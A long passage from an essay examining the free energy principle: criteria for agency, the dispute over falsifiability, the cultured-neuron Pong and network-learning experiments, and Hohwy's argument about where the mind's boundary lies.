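Kirchhoff later tried to distinguish living from nonliving things with an idea from outside the theory. He and van Es argue that adjusting one's coupling to the world is only a contingent feature of autonomy. They define autonomy by combining two enactivist ideas, precariousness and a network of processes that maintains itself. A cell meets this definition, but a pebble doesn't. A river's current moves the pebble and other stones wear it down, but this wear does nothing to maintain the current.

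Van Es and Kirchhoff then tried to express autonomy in terms of Markov blankets. The theory describes mutual influence well, but one process can enable another without getting anything directly back from it. A description of how two processes are coupled also may not distinguish mutual support from mutual disruption. Finally, the translation implies that if one process stopped, the surprise would spread until every process failed, whereas real organisms can often survive the loss of one. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can reproduce only a limited version of autonomy.

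Even the full version has trouble excluding the candle flame. The flame's heat melts wax, the wick draws the wax up, and the burning wax produces more heat. Each process would soon stop without the others. A defender could add that a living system must also build a boundary and regulate what crosses it, which would exclude the flame. But that requirement comes from biology, like the rest of the definition.

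### Measuring degrees

The simplest way to rank systems by how much model evidence they gather is by average surprisal, but this places pebbles above mice. Kirchhoff and colleagues accept something close to this ranking when they say that the ultimate aim of adaptive active inference is to become like one of Huygens's pendulums, in a world so predictable that there is nothing left to decide. Their example is the sea squirt, which is said to eat its own brain once it has found a place to settle. Judged by average surprisal, the settled animal would have made progress, even though it could no longer plan.

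Average surprisal also depends on how finely we divide up a system's states. The earlier system with 100 states, which spends most of its time in five of them, has an average surprisal of 1.96 nats. If we split each state into two equally likely halves, the average rises to 2.65 nats, though the system hasn't changed. We can use model evidence to compare how well two models predict the same observations. But a mouse and a pebble have different observations, so we learn little by comparing their totals.

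Friston has also distinguished active from inert particles by their "information length", which van Es and Kirchhoff explain roughly as the range of states a system moves through. A pebble has a low information length, but a beach of pebbles shifting with the waves and weather has far more varied internal states. They argue that a large enough nonliving system could start to look like a single bacterium by this measure. Information length may be useful for some purposes, but it measures complexity rather than agency.

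Planning is easier to measure. Suppose a mouse has learned that a left-hand tunnel leads to grain and a right-hand one to seeds. It then eats grain somewhere else and becomes ill. If it takes the right-hand tunnel next time, it is probably using a model of where each tunnel leads, because a mouse acting from habit would go left until it learned not to. By adding junctions, we could estimate how many steps ahead the mouse can plan. Planning is only one ability that some self-evidencing systems have, and a mouse that scored badly could still be very good at staying alive.

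### Four criteria

Since no single scale works, it is more informative to ask four separate questions about a system:

1. Does it accrue model evidence? It must have a model of its own, and learning or action must raise the probability that this model gives to its input.
2. Does it influence its input? What it does now must affect what it receives later.
3. Does its persistence depend on predictive success? It must be likely to break down or die if its predictions go badly wrong.
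4. Does it model the consequences of its own actions? It must represent what would happen if it acted in different ways, and use this to choose.

| System | Accrues model evidence | Influences its input | Persists by predicting well | Models consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled pendulum | Only under an observer's model | Yes, through the beam | No | No |
| Ordinary thermostat | Only under an observer's model | Yes, by heating the room | No | No |
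| Bacterium | Arguably, by adjusting to recent concentrations | Yes, by swimming | Yes, if we count its responses as predictions | Probably not |
| Planning mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program that learns to forecast the weather meets the first criterion but not the second, because it improves its model but can't change the weather. The heating controller with a forecast meets the second and fourth but not the third. If it predicts badly, the house gets cold and the controller goes on existing until its owner replaces it. Its survival does depend on its predictions to some extent, but only because the owner cares about them. The same is true of a language model that a company keeps or retires according to how well it performs. A mouse's survival depends directly on its predictions, because the cold kills it if it gets them wrong.

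## Whether the claim is empty and what experiments can test

Suppose biologists found a strain of mice that left their nests every night to lie in the snow. This would astonish anyone who studies mice, but it would not refute the free energy principle. A defender could say that the mice have a model in which cold nights are likely and lie in the snow to gather evidence for it. If the mice went back to their nests a week later, the defender could say they had a different model.

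Critics conclude that self-evidencing is true by definition and so explains nothing. By Bayes' rule, if a claim would hold whatever happened, we are certain of it from the start and no observation can make us more certain. If the critics are right, then, no evidence could support the theory. Friston and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call the principle "(almost) tautological" and present it as a description of things "defined in a particular way". Whether a living mouse fits that definition is a separate question, which the technical disputes over the derivation don't settle.

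### Principles and process theories

Hohwy replies to the charge by distinguishing the principle, which he develops a priori, from the process theories that experiments can test. One process theory might be that certain cells in a mouse's cortex fire in proportion to the gap between the skin temperature the brain predicts and the one it senses. If researchers recorded from the cells and found that they don't, they would give up that theory and look for another way the brain might minimize free energy.

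Like Hohwy, Friston and colleagues compare the free energy principle with the principle of least action. They admit that no one can learn how to throw a ball from the principle of least action. But once we specify the ball and the forces on it, we can use the principle to simulate the ball's flight. With the free energy principle, we have to specify a generative model, and choosing a particular model means committing to a theory that could be false.

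*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* rejects the comparison with the principle of stationary action. Mathematicians can prove that certain equations pick out the paths along which an action is stationary. But physicists also claim that real balls and planets follow such paths, and this could have turned out to be false. The *Walkthrough* suggests a closer parallel with Noether's theorem, which links continuous symmetries to conserved quantities. For example, if the laws governing a system stay the same over time, the system conserves energy. Finding a system that loses energy could not refute the theorem, because we would conclude that the system lacked the symmetry.

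The *Walkthrough* is right about this, and Noether's theorem also shows that a claim nobody can refute may be extremely useful. But physicists can find out whether a system has a symmetry without first checking whether it conserves energy. The defender of the snow-loving mice had no independent way to find out what the mice expected.

In an endnote, Hohwy cites newer work that assigns every existing system an action, which is its free energy added up along its path. This makes the mathematics look more like physics, but to write down the action for a mouse, we need a probability for everything that might happen to the mouse. For a thrown ball, we need only its mass and the strength of gravity, and the same method works for other balls.

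The distinction between principles and process theories also came late. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) acknowledges that the literature first presented the principle as a "theory of cortical function" and a "unified brain theory". The paper instead classes the principle as a formal structure with no specific empirical content.

In *Is the Brain an Organ for Free Energy Minimisation?* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that defenders of this idea equivocate between two claims. The first is that we can redescribe any self-organising system as minimizing free energy, which is plausible but has no important implications for how brains work. The second is that such systems stay in existence by minimizing free energy. This would be informative about brains if true, but we can't infer it just from the systems' existence.

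Hohwy could offer only the redescription and rely on separate evidence for each process theory. But he also says that, on his approach, predictive processing is "motivated directly from a fundamental understanding of the existence of self-organising systems". A redescription can't provide that motivation, because it would fit a mouse equally well if the mouse's brain contained no prediction errors.

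Matteo Colombo and Cory Wright point out in *First Principles in the Life Sciences* (2021) that people have called the principle a postulate, an unfalsifiable principle, a natural law and an imperative. They understandably find its status unclear, since a natural law could turn out to be false and an agent could disobey an imperative.

*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) discusses how to assign credit and blame for a model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly predicts when a mouse will leave a cold burrow by assuming that the mouse minimizes free energy, that its beliefs form a bell curve and that it prefers 37 degrees. To find out which assumption deserves the credit, we would have to replace them one at a time and see when the predictions got worse. Researchers can't credit the free energy principle for a model's success if they never blame it when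 a model fails.

### "As if" and the map

Friston's papers often say that a system behaves "as if" it were making inferences. He explains the phrase in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, a response to Michael Kirchhoff's *The Idealized Mind* (2025), which argues that we can attribute generative models and inference to the brain only by idealizing it. Friston says the phrase refers to a mathematical equivalence "that lends itself to multiple interpretations". An astronomer can treat the moon as a sphere with a position and velocity and describe its motion exactly at that scale, although someone landing there would need to know about the craters. Friston says that we can likewise describe the activity of large groups of neurons exactly, at a suitable scale, as inference under a generative model.

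The comparison with the moon supports the calculations better than it supports the word "inference". People who describe a brain as if it were inferring often conclude that it has beliefs, whereas nobody who treats the moon as a perfect sphere concludes that it has no craters. Also, if the same equations describe both a group of neurons and a Bayesian calculation, the equations alone don't favour the psychological description over the physical one.

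Mel Andrews's *The Math Is Not the Territory* (2021) uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between a model's structure, which is the mathematics, and its construal, which is what the modeller takes the mathematics to represent. For example, the same equation can describe a weight on a spring or the current in a circuit. Andrews proposes to use "free energy principle" only for the structure. Under this usage, it is a category mistake to demand that the principle be falsifiable or biologically realistic, so many of its critics have been attacking the wrong thing. Its supporters, however, can't use the structure alone to show that a mouse has beliefs.

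Treating a feature of a model as a feature of the thing it models confuses the map with the territory. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) argues that accusing the free energy principle of this mistake is itself a fallacy. The principle is a model of systems that model their surroundings, so in this case the territory behaves like a map.

A scientist can coherently model a system that has its own model. A psychologist can describe a taxi driver's mental map of London, and the description may be correct because the driver really has one. But the psychologist needs evidence of the map, such as the driver's ability to find a new route when a road is closed. The taxi usually arriving isn't enough. Fitting the equations for inference isn't enough either, because the steam engine's governor fitted them even though its estimate of the engine's state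 never changed.

*Blankets, heat, and why free energy has not illuminated the workings* (2022) is more critical of the principle than Andrews is. It calls the idea that the principle has a meaningful physical or neuronal interpretation "unsupported".

### What an unfalsifiable principle can still do

Hohwy's main answer is that the principle unifies research on attention, choice and the self, so researchers can avoid explaining them with separate constructs that might contradict one another. He says that self-evidencing "wants to have its cake and eat it too", because every theory must conform to it and yet many existing theories already do. This may help people in different fields understand one another. But if almost any theory can conform, conforming gives us little reason to believe a theory.

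A process theory can do more by connecting things we would otherwise measure separately. In the earlier formula, a mouse expects a skin temperature of 37 degrees and gets a reading of 35. If the two variances are both 1, its best estimate is 36. If numbing the skin triples the variance of the reading, the best estimate rises to 36.5, and the incentive to act, meaning how quickly free energy falls as the skin warms, drops by half. The theory therefore predicts that a numb mouse will believe it is warmer and try less hard to get warm, by amounts that both depend on the variance of the reading. A theory with separate systems for perception and action could allow one to change without the other.

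This is a risky prediction. If the numb mouse shivered as hard as ever, we would have to reject the formula, at least for mice, but we could keep the free energy principle because some other formula might fit.

In *Why I'm Not into the Free Energy Principle*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he has yet to see a concrete claim about the brain's algorithms that isn't easier to discuss without the principle. He imagines a lizard that goes to warm spots when it is cold and cool spots when it is hot. We could say that it learned to do this because changes in temperature reward it, or that it "predicts" a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction come true. Byrnes thinks the second description only adds confusion.

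Byrnes also argues that the brain can't use the same algorithm to learn what to predict and how to act, even if we can write one equation that covers both. When a prediction fails, the brain can find out from the senses what it should have predicted, but when an action goes badly, it doesn't find out which other action would have gone better.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* argues that imposing a reward-learning algorithm on the lizard is no more "normal" than imposing active inference, and that we should test which better predicts its behaviour. It adds that active inference is more general, since it includes a form of reward learning as a special case. It also argues that even if perception and action use different algorithms, they operate in the same body, so what they do together is worth studying.

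The last point is fair, but it doesn't answer Byrnes's argument about learning. Generality also has a drawback as well as benefits, because model evidence penalizes a theory for spreading its probability over more possible results.

The reply also concedes that much of the literature "papers over" the step from the free energy principle to active inference, and it treats active inference as inspired by the principle, not derived from it. If that is correct, even an experiment that confirmed active inference wouldn't show that agents must plan this way to exist. The reply cites an experiment in which brain cells in a dish played a video game, which it presents as a result that is hard to make sense of without these ideas.

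### Neurons that play Pong

For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (2022), Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew cortical cells from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on grids of electrodes. They connected each culture to a simulated game of Pong, in which a paddle has to intercept a moving ball. Eight electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on the ball's position. Activity in one region of the culture moved the paddle up, and activity in another moved it down.

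Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to make their input less surprising, they should be trainable with only predictable and unpredictable input. After a hit, all the electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells got four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball then set off in a random direction.

The first main experiment compared the first 5 minutes of play with the following 15, over 399 sessions. In 239 of them, living cultures played with full information. The rest were controls that used electrode grids with no cells, cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, or a simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. Only the cultures with full information improved. They had longer rallies and missed the first ball less often, and in the later period their average rallies were longer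 than those of every control group.

The probability that chance alone would produce an improvement as large as the mouse cells' is about 5 in 100 million. But the 239 sessions came from only 20 cultures, and if the calculation treats sessions from the same culture as independent, it overstates the certainty. The human cells also began by playing worse than the controls, so part of their improvement was catching up. And the cultures didn't reliably retain what they had learned from one session to the next.

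A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied what happened after a miss. Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the cells' activity, as a stand-in for average surprise.

| Condition | After a miss | Average rally length during a session | Entropy of the cells' activity after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Unpredictable stimulation, then a random restart | Increased | Rose |
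| Silent | No stimulation for the same time, then a random restart | No significant increase | Rose to a higher level than in the stimulus condition |
| No feedback | The ball bounced and play continued | No significant increase | No significant change |

The cultures in the silent condition still did better late in the session than those with no feedback. Kagan and colleagues explain the order of the results by how unpredictable the input was. Random stimulation is very unpredictable, a random restart is less so, and a ball that just bounces is the least, which fits the rally results. But by the measure they had chosen for surprise, the silent condition was the most surprising of the three, and the cells learned less from it than from random stimulation. They acknowledge that the entropy of the cells' activity need not match the entropy of the input, and they call the results supportive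 but "not conclusive".

Besides being less predictable, the stimulation after a miss lasted 40 times as long as the stimulation after a hit and had a much lower frequency. To separate these factors, researchers could use the same four-second pattern after every miss and a short burst that varies from hit to hit. If predictability drives the learning, the cells should now learn to miss. If they still learned to hit, some other property of the stimulation would have to explain it. Kagan and colleagues mention that high-frequency pulses might strengthen whichever connections had just produced a hit, which would be an ordinary learning mechanism.

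The experiment gives good evidence that cultured neurons can change their activity in response to its consequences, and weaker evidence that they do so to avoid surprise. It couldn't have refuted the free energy principle, because if the cultures had failed to improve, a defender could have said that the random stimulation wasn't surprising under the cells' own model.

Much of the public argument was about terminology. Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues (2023) wrote in *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a letter with 30 signatories, that the paper had drawn positive media coverage but a widespread negative reaction from scientists. They considered its terms unsupported and its claims oversold. An expert reaction published by the Science Media Centre called the results unsurprising and described the cells' behaviour as "simple" circuit responses. Kagan himself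 told Scientific American that the cells show no signs of consciousness.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a "deflationary" sense, to mean being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. They compared this to the technical use of "surprise" and "belief" in the free energy literature, and suggested that future papers include glossaries. By this definition, a bacterium is probably sentient too. A glossary would help, but the word "sentience" in a title will still mislead anyone who doesn't know the definition, as will the statement that a pebble gathers evidence for its own existence.

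*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, from 2025, uses the same system to compare how efficiently the cultures learn with deep reinforcement learning, in which artificial neural networks learn from reward. This comparison wouldn't settle whether the cultures learn by avoiding surprise.

### Predicting how a network will change

In *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023) note that some people consider the principle irrefutable because it can describe any biological data. They therefore apply it to a particular system and test whether it can make numerical predictions about data they haven't used yet.

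Researchers grew cortical cells from rat embryos on a grid of 64 electrodes and stimulated them through 32 of the electrodes. Two hidden sources, each on or off at random, determined the stimulation. Half of the 32 inputs copied the first source 75% of the time and the second source 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. The task resembles following one of two speakers at a party when every microphone picks up both. If each source is on half the time, a single active input from the first group raises the probability that the first source is on from 50% to 87.5%.

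Each session presented 256 patterns, one a second, and all 100 sessions used the same sequence. During training, some neurons came to respond mainly to the first source and others mainly to the second, although they received no labels for the sources. A drug that blocks a receptor involved in strengthening connections between neurons reduced this effect.

To connect the result with free energy, Isomura and colleagues modelled the culture as a simple neural network. They used the equation for the network's activity to derive a cost function, a quantity that the activity tends to lower. They had already shown that this function has the same form as variational free energy under a particular generative model. In that model, the neurons' activity represents beliefs about the sources, connection strengths represent beliefs about how the sources produce the inputs, and firing thresholds represent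 the prior probability that a source is on.

They tested the last of these with drugs. One made the neurons more excitable, which should be like raising the prior from 50% to 80%, and another made them less excitable, like lowering it to 20%. Either change made it harder for neurons to specialize, in the simulations and in the cultures. This agrees with the theory, but most neuroscientists would expect a network to learn badly anyway if its neurons fired far too much or too little.

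Predicting learning was the more demanding test. Isomura and colleagues estimated the model's starting values from the first 10 sessions, then calculated how the connections should change over the remaining 90 if they moved down the slope of free energy. In 30 experiments, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4%, and the model predicted more than 80% of the neurons' responses in session 100. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, calls this the most direct evidence yet that such networks perform variational Bayesian inference.

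This is better evidence than the Pong experiment provides, because the prediction could easily have been wrong. A cost function that describes how neurons fire needn't also describe how their connections change, but here the same function worked for both. However, Isomura and colleagues estimated the connection strengths by fitting the network model to the neurons' responses rather than measuring them directly, so the 4% is the difference between a prediction and an estimate that both depend on that model. The figures would also be less impressive if a simpler forecast, such as one that extended the trend of the first 10 sessions, did about as well.

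The rule the researchers derived for the connections is also familiar. It strengthens connections between cells that are active together, as neuroscientists have long proposed, and adds a term that keeps activity within bounds. A neuroscientist who had never heard of free energy could have written the same rule and made the same predictions. The results therefore support the rule, but they support the free energy principle only to the extent that it gave the researchers a reason to choose that rule.

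If the predictions had failed, Isomura and colleagues could have concluded that the simple network was a poor model of the culture, or that the neurons had a different generative model. They cite a theorem that lets us view any system that minimizes a cost function under uncertainty as performing Bayesian inference. So if the connections had followed another rule that also lowered a cost, researchers could have looked for the corresponding generative model. But the experiment could have refuted the more specific claim that one cost function governs both the firing of these neurons and the growth of their connections.

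## Where the boundary of the self-evidencing system lies

When researchers grow neurons on a grid of electrodes, they know exactly where the system ends. The cells are inside, the program that chooses the stimulation is outside, and the electrodes connect the two. The boundary is harder to draw for a mouse, because its brain, heart, fur and grass-lined nest all help to keep it warm.

Model evidence is the probability of some observations, and what counts as an observation depends on where the system ends. We therefore can't calculate it until we settle where the boundary lies. Hohwy thinks the system consists of the nervous system and the sensory organs. His opponents think it also includes the rest of the body, and sometimes tools or a whole habitat.

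### The argument for a mind behind the senses

Hohwy's argument in *Noûs* has four steps:

1. A self-evidencing system needs a line with its model and its evidence on one side and the hidden causes of that evidence on the other.
2. The system can only infer what lies beyond this line.
3. In humans, the line falls at the sensory organs.
4. So the human mind lies within the line, and the rest of the body, tools and other people lie outside it.

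When a householder infers from a footprint that there was a burglar, the footprint and his hypothesis are on one side of the boundary and the burglar is on the other. Without that boundary, he would have nothing to infer. Hohwy therefore requires anyone who explains the mind by prediction error to say where the boundary is. He also draws a sceptical conclusion about the external world from the boundary, but a boundary could lead to scepticism wherever it was.

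Hohwy's conclusion that the mind lies within the boundary depends on his assumption that minimizing prediction error accounts for every mental process. Someone who thinks remembering involves more than minimizing prediction error could accept the boundary and still place part of the mind outside it.

Hohwy allows that things other than neurons could be inside the boundary. He calls his theory functionalist, meaning that a part's function matters rather than its material. A brain combined with other equipment could in principle minimize prediction error as a single system. *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon* (2017) adds that a model is internal because it is inside a Markov blanket, not because it is in the brain. Where the boundary lies in humans therefore depends on how humans work.

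Hohwy places the boundary at the sensory organs because things in the body and the world affect one another before they affect the senses. When someone reaches for a phone in a drawer, what they see depends on the phone, the clutter on top of it and the position of their fingers. Hohwy argues that, to predict this, the brain has to represent all three as separate causes and work out their combined effect. That makes the fingers a hidden cause, like the phone. He says the same of the muscles, the heartbeat and the digestive system, which he considers as hidden in principle as distant galaxies.

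For movement, he places the boundary mainly in the dorsal horn of the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions meet signals from the muscles.

Acting doesn't extend the mind any further. Someone who changes the television channel has learned that a certain outgoing signal to the finger usually precedes a change in what they see on the screen. In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Hohwy argues that we can explain what the brain does by these links between outgoing and incoming signals, without mentioning the television, even though the links wouldn't exist without it.

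Placing the boundary "at the sensory organs" still leaves its exact location unclear. Hohwy sometimes means the layers of tissue that contain the receptors, but elsewhere he excludes only the parts of the body that don't function as sensory organs. A mouse's whisker, for example, is a dead hair with receptors around its root. It is outside the mouse's mind if the boundary is at the receptors, but inside if the boundary depends on function. A blind person's cane works in much the same way as a whisker, so it is hard to include the whisker because of its function and still exclude the cane.

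### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument that the mind extends beyond the body comes from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. In 1998 they imagined a man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook to record everything he needs to remember. When he wants to go to the museum, he looks up the address, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that if a process would count as cognitive in the head, it should also count outside it. By that principle, the notebook is part of Otto's memory.

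Hohwy gives three arguments against this, all addressed to people who accept that the mind minimizes prediction error.

Hohwy argues that Otto's notebook has the wrong role to be part of the system, because it doesn't exchange predictions and errors with Otto's brain as the levels of the cortex do with one another. This is a reasonable argument for excluding a paper notebook. Hohwy means it to cover phones too, but it is weaker against a phone that predicts Otto's position, detects a wrong turn and sends him a correction.

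Hohwy thinks the system that gathers evidence for itself is most likely the ordinary biological organism, without tools such as a notebook or a gun. A creature's surprisal depends on the states it tends to occupy over the long run, but someone who shoots a tiger with a gun reduces prediction error only for a moment.

Unlike the hunter, Otto relies on his notebook every day. Hohwy himself says that without it Otto would have difficulty staying in his expected states, and might literally get lost. Suppose Otto expects to reach his destination on 95% of his trips, and with the notebook he does. His average surprisal is then 0.20 nats per trip. If he arrives on only 40% of his trips without the notebook, the average rises to 1.82 nats.

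These figures don't settle whether the notebook is part of Otto. People also do badly without oxygen, and nobody concludes that the air is part of the mind. And to calculate the figures, we had to treat arriving or getting lost as something that Otto observes, so we had already decided where Otto ended.

**An extended mind would imply more than one agent.** Otto has to represent his notebook to find and read it, so the notebook lies outside his ordinary boundary. If it is also part of his mind, it lies inside a second, wider boundary. Each boundary would enclose a model with its own evidence, and Hohwy treats evidence for such a model as evidence that an agent exists. There would then be two overlapping agents instead of one. Hohwy finds this unattractive but not inconceivable.

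However, notebooks aren't the only things a mind can both represent and include. A patient who looks at a scan of her own brain represents her brain as a cause of what she sees, and Hohwy accepts that the brain is a hidden cause. This doesn't place her brain outside her mind, so the argument has to rest on the drawbacks of positing the extra agent.

Hohwy concedes that his three arguments are not conclusive, so he offers another explanation of why the notebook seems special. Otto expects it to be unusually reliable, so he gives high precision to what he reads in it and ranks plans that involve consulting it above plans that don't. On this account, the notebook is a trusted cause of his sensations, like a colleague who is always right.

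Clark and Chalmers had already objected to explanations of this kind. We don't say that Inga consults her memory because she has a belief about it, so it seems needlessly complicated to say this about Otto and his notebook. Hohwy replies that the two expect different sensations. Otto's plan includes seeing the page. Inga's memory leads her to expect certain streets, but she doesn't expect to see the memory itself.

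This difference would remain even if Otto used the notebook without thinking. But Clark and Chalmers knew that Otto needs his eyes to use his notebook and that Inga doesn't need hers to use her memory, and they denied that this disqualifies the notebook. To show that it does, Hohwy needs the premise that nothing beyond the senses can be part of a mind, which the notebook example was meant to test.

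### Whether the theory requires this line

Fabry (2017), in *Transcending the evidentiary boundary*, argues that Hohwy gets his boundary from an analogy that is too weak to make an internalist reading necessary. In his *Noûs* paper, Hohwy draws the analogy with statistics. A statistician has samples of rainfall and their average but not the rain itself, and Hohwy thinks a similar gap separates the brain's models from the world.

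The comparison supports a distinction between evidence and its causes, but scientists draw that distinction in different places depending on which instruments they trust. An astronomer who trusts her spectroscope treats its reading as evidence and the star as the hidden cause. If she suspects a fault, the spectroscope becomes a hidden cause too, and she tests it on a lamp whose spectrum she knows. She has no statistical reason to draw a permanent line at the surface of her eyes, so Fabry is right that the analogy doesn't establish Hohwy's boundary.

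Fabry also prefers explanatory pluralism to what she calls Hohwy's monism. A pluralist could explain some abilities by what happens in the brain and others by how brain, body and surroundings interact. Hohwy accepts that such interactions can explain a good deal, but denies that they blur the line between the mind and what it infers. Burr and Jones, critics of Hohwy who examine the same boundary, grant that he may be right to reject certain theses of embodied cognition.

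In *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, Hohwy relies less on the earlier analogy and more on the Markov blanket to define the boundary. The blanket seems a firmer basis because it has a mathematical definition, but a single animal has many blankets.

### Boundaries inside boundaries

Suppose the weather affects the wall of a nest, the wall affects a mouse's skin, and the skin affects the mouse's core, with no other links between them. Once we know the temperature of the skin, knowing the wall's temperature doesn't help us predict the core's, so the skin is a blanket around the core. The wall is also a blanket, around the whole mouse, because once we know its temperature, knowing the weather doesn't help us predict the temperature of the skin or the core. We can use the mathematics to find a blanket for whichever inside we choose, but not to decide which inside to choose.

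Supporters of the free energy principle often welcome this. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe living things as blankets made of blankets, from single cells to whole animals and outwards into the local environment. Two birds that learn each other's song could also have a joint blanket, as could a larger group.

Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), argues against Hohwy's conclusion on the grounds that the Markov property doesn't pick out a single, fixed boundary in living things. For example, an insect's boundary changes when it turns from a caterpillar into a moth. On a view like Clark's, a person's boundary might also change when she picks up a cane. Clark thinks that minds can still have boundaries, but that boundaries which can multiply and move support the embodied and extended views.

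Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein have defended a similar position at length. *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a post on the Brains blog, summarizes their view that the boundary of the mind "forms in action and is negotiable", so the machinery that minimizes prediction error can come to include things in the environment.

Hohwy had noticed that the problem also arises when we move the boundary inwards. If we exclude the lowest level of the cortex, the remaining levels still have a model, evidence and hidden causes to infer, which now include the excluded level. We could repeat this until only a tiny agent was left, so each of us would contain a series of nested agents.

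Hohwy considers two replies. The first is to accept all the agents and let our question determine which one to discuss. If we ask why a mouse turned left and not right, the relevant agent is whichever system made the difference. Hohwy sees that this makes the extended mind easy to accept. If we ask why Otto went to one street and not another, the answer may be the entry in his notebook, so the relevant agent would include the notebook. He worries that we might then switch agents without noticing, and attribute to Otto alone what is true only of Otto with his notebook.

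In the reply he calls more principled, Hohwy ranks the agents by how well they minimize prediction error over the long run. The agent that deserves our attention is the one best at returning to a limited, "but not too small", set of states. He expects this to be the nervous system of an ordinary organism, because smaller agents can't actively visit enough states and extended agents don't keep their entropy low for long.

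This is hard to turn into a workable ranking. When a system has a countable list of possible states, adding a part can never lower its total entropy. Suppose Otto's brain has an entropy of 1.96 nats and his notebook, which varies independently, has an entropy of 0.10. Together they have 2.06 nats, so the brain alone ranks higher. But half of the brain would rank at least as high as the whole, and a cell that never changed would rank highest. Requiring the system to be "not too small" excludes the cell but leaves the minimum size undefined. If we divide the total by the number of parts instead, the brain and notebook average 1.03 nats and rank above the brain alone.

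Hohwy also gives two different answers about which system does best over the long run. He picks the biological organism when he argues against the notebook, but the organism's nervous system when he ranks the nested agents. Without a heart and lungs, a nervous system stays in its usual states for only a few minutes. If the criterion is how long a system lasts, the boundary should go around the whole body, and the organs he placed outside the mind would be inside the self-evidencing system.

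A defender could say that a nervous system in a living body lasts as long as the body does. But this defence relies on things outside the nervous system to keep it going, and by that standard half a brain may last just as long.

### Levels of the brain that are hidden from each other

Some critics go further and say that nested boundaries make Hohwy's position inconsistent. If A is the highest level of the cortex and B and C are the next two levels down, then A predicts the activity of B, so by his rule B is a hidden cause that A has to represent. But A and B together also form a system, which predicts the activity of C. This system has direct access to B, because B is part of it, and so doesn't need to represent B. Level A therefore seems both to need a representation of B and not to need one.

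The contradiction disappears if "hidden" always means hidden from a particular system. B is hidden from A but not from the pair that A and B form, because B is part of that pair. It is also reasonable that a level has to infer what the level below is doing, since the two exchange only certain signals.

But this solution weakens the argument about the mind. Hohwy calls the division between inner and outer strict, and says that the mind cannot extend into the world of hidden causes. If "hidden" is relative to a system, every system has an equally strict boundary, including the system made up of Otto and his notebook, for which the museum is still a hidden cause. Strictness then gives us no reason to prefer the boundary at the sensory organs.

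### A way of living as the model

Some enactivists reject the free energy principle, but others accept it and dispute only Hohwy's reading of it. In *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*, Gallagher and Allen (2016) distinguish three views of predictive models. They associate predictive coding with internal Bayesian models and predictive processing with a simple form of embodiment. They call the enactivist view "predictive engagement".

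Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld argue that the free-energy principle applies to the whole system of animal and environment, not just the brain. They also think that the "inference" in it is too weak to resemble a scientist testing hypotheses. As well as keeping its core at 37 degrees, a mouse sleeps in a nest by day, searches for food at night and huddles with other mice in the cold. On this reading, the mouse's way of living is what persists, and each night it spends living that way is evidence for it.

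"A tale of two densities", a 2020 paper by Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, offers mathematical support for this reading. The two densities are the probability distributions that free energy compares: the mouse's current beliefs, q(h), and the generative model, p(s, h | m). Ramstead and his co-authors say that an organism's internal states encode the beliefs, and that the organism enacts the generative model through its actions rather than storing it as a picture of the world.

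A self-evidencing system gathers evidence for its generative model. In Friston's physics, that model is the pattern in which the mouse and its surroundings usually vary together. The pattern involves the mouse's fur, burrow and food as well as its brain, so the boundary is wider and the whole organism in its surroundings gains evidence. The mouse's beliefs help the pattern continue, and so does its thick fur, which helps to make warmth usual even if no part of the brain represents fur.

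This is the best argument against Hohwy's boundary because it relies on the theory's own definition of the model rather than a controversial example like the notebook. It also explains why an animal's survival can depend on so much that its brain does not represent.

But a pattern can involve the nest even if the nest is not part of the system that gathers the evidence. Model evidence is still p(s | m), the probability of the mouse's *sensations* given the model, so even on the enactive reading the calculation has to separate sensations from their hidden causes. If we moved the nest inside the boundary, the temperature of the mouse's skin would become an internal state. The observations would then be whatever reached the nest from outside, and we would be calculating the evidence for a different system.

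Hohwy raises a related challenge for enactivists, who say that the processes in an organism enable one another. He challenges them to explain this in a way that doesn't turn into self-evidencing behind a boundary. They could answer that the heart and the blood vessels keep each other going without either being evidence for anything. That answer describes metabolism well, but it no longer explains life as the gathering of evidence.

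### Catching a ball

Enactivists can also point to skills in which perception and movement depend on each other from moment to moment. Clark's example, which Hohwy discusses, is a baseball fielder catching a high ball. Fielders seem to run so that the ball keeps moving through their field of view in a simple way, rather than estimating its speed and angle and calculating where it will land.

In one version of this strategy, the fielder attends to how steeply they have to look up, measured by the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from them. Suppose a ball starts out rising at 20 metres per second while travelling towards the fielder at 15 metres per second. If we ignore air resistance and round gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the ball lands 60 metres away after four seconds. The ratio changes like this:

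| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 metres behind the landing point | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 metres in front of the landing point | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

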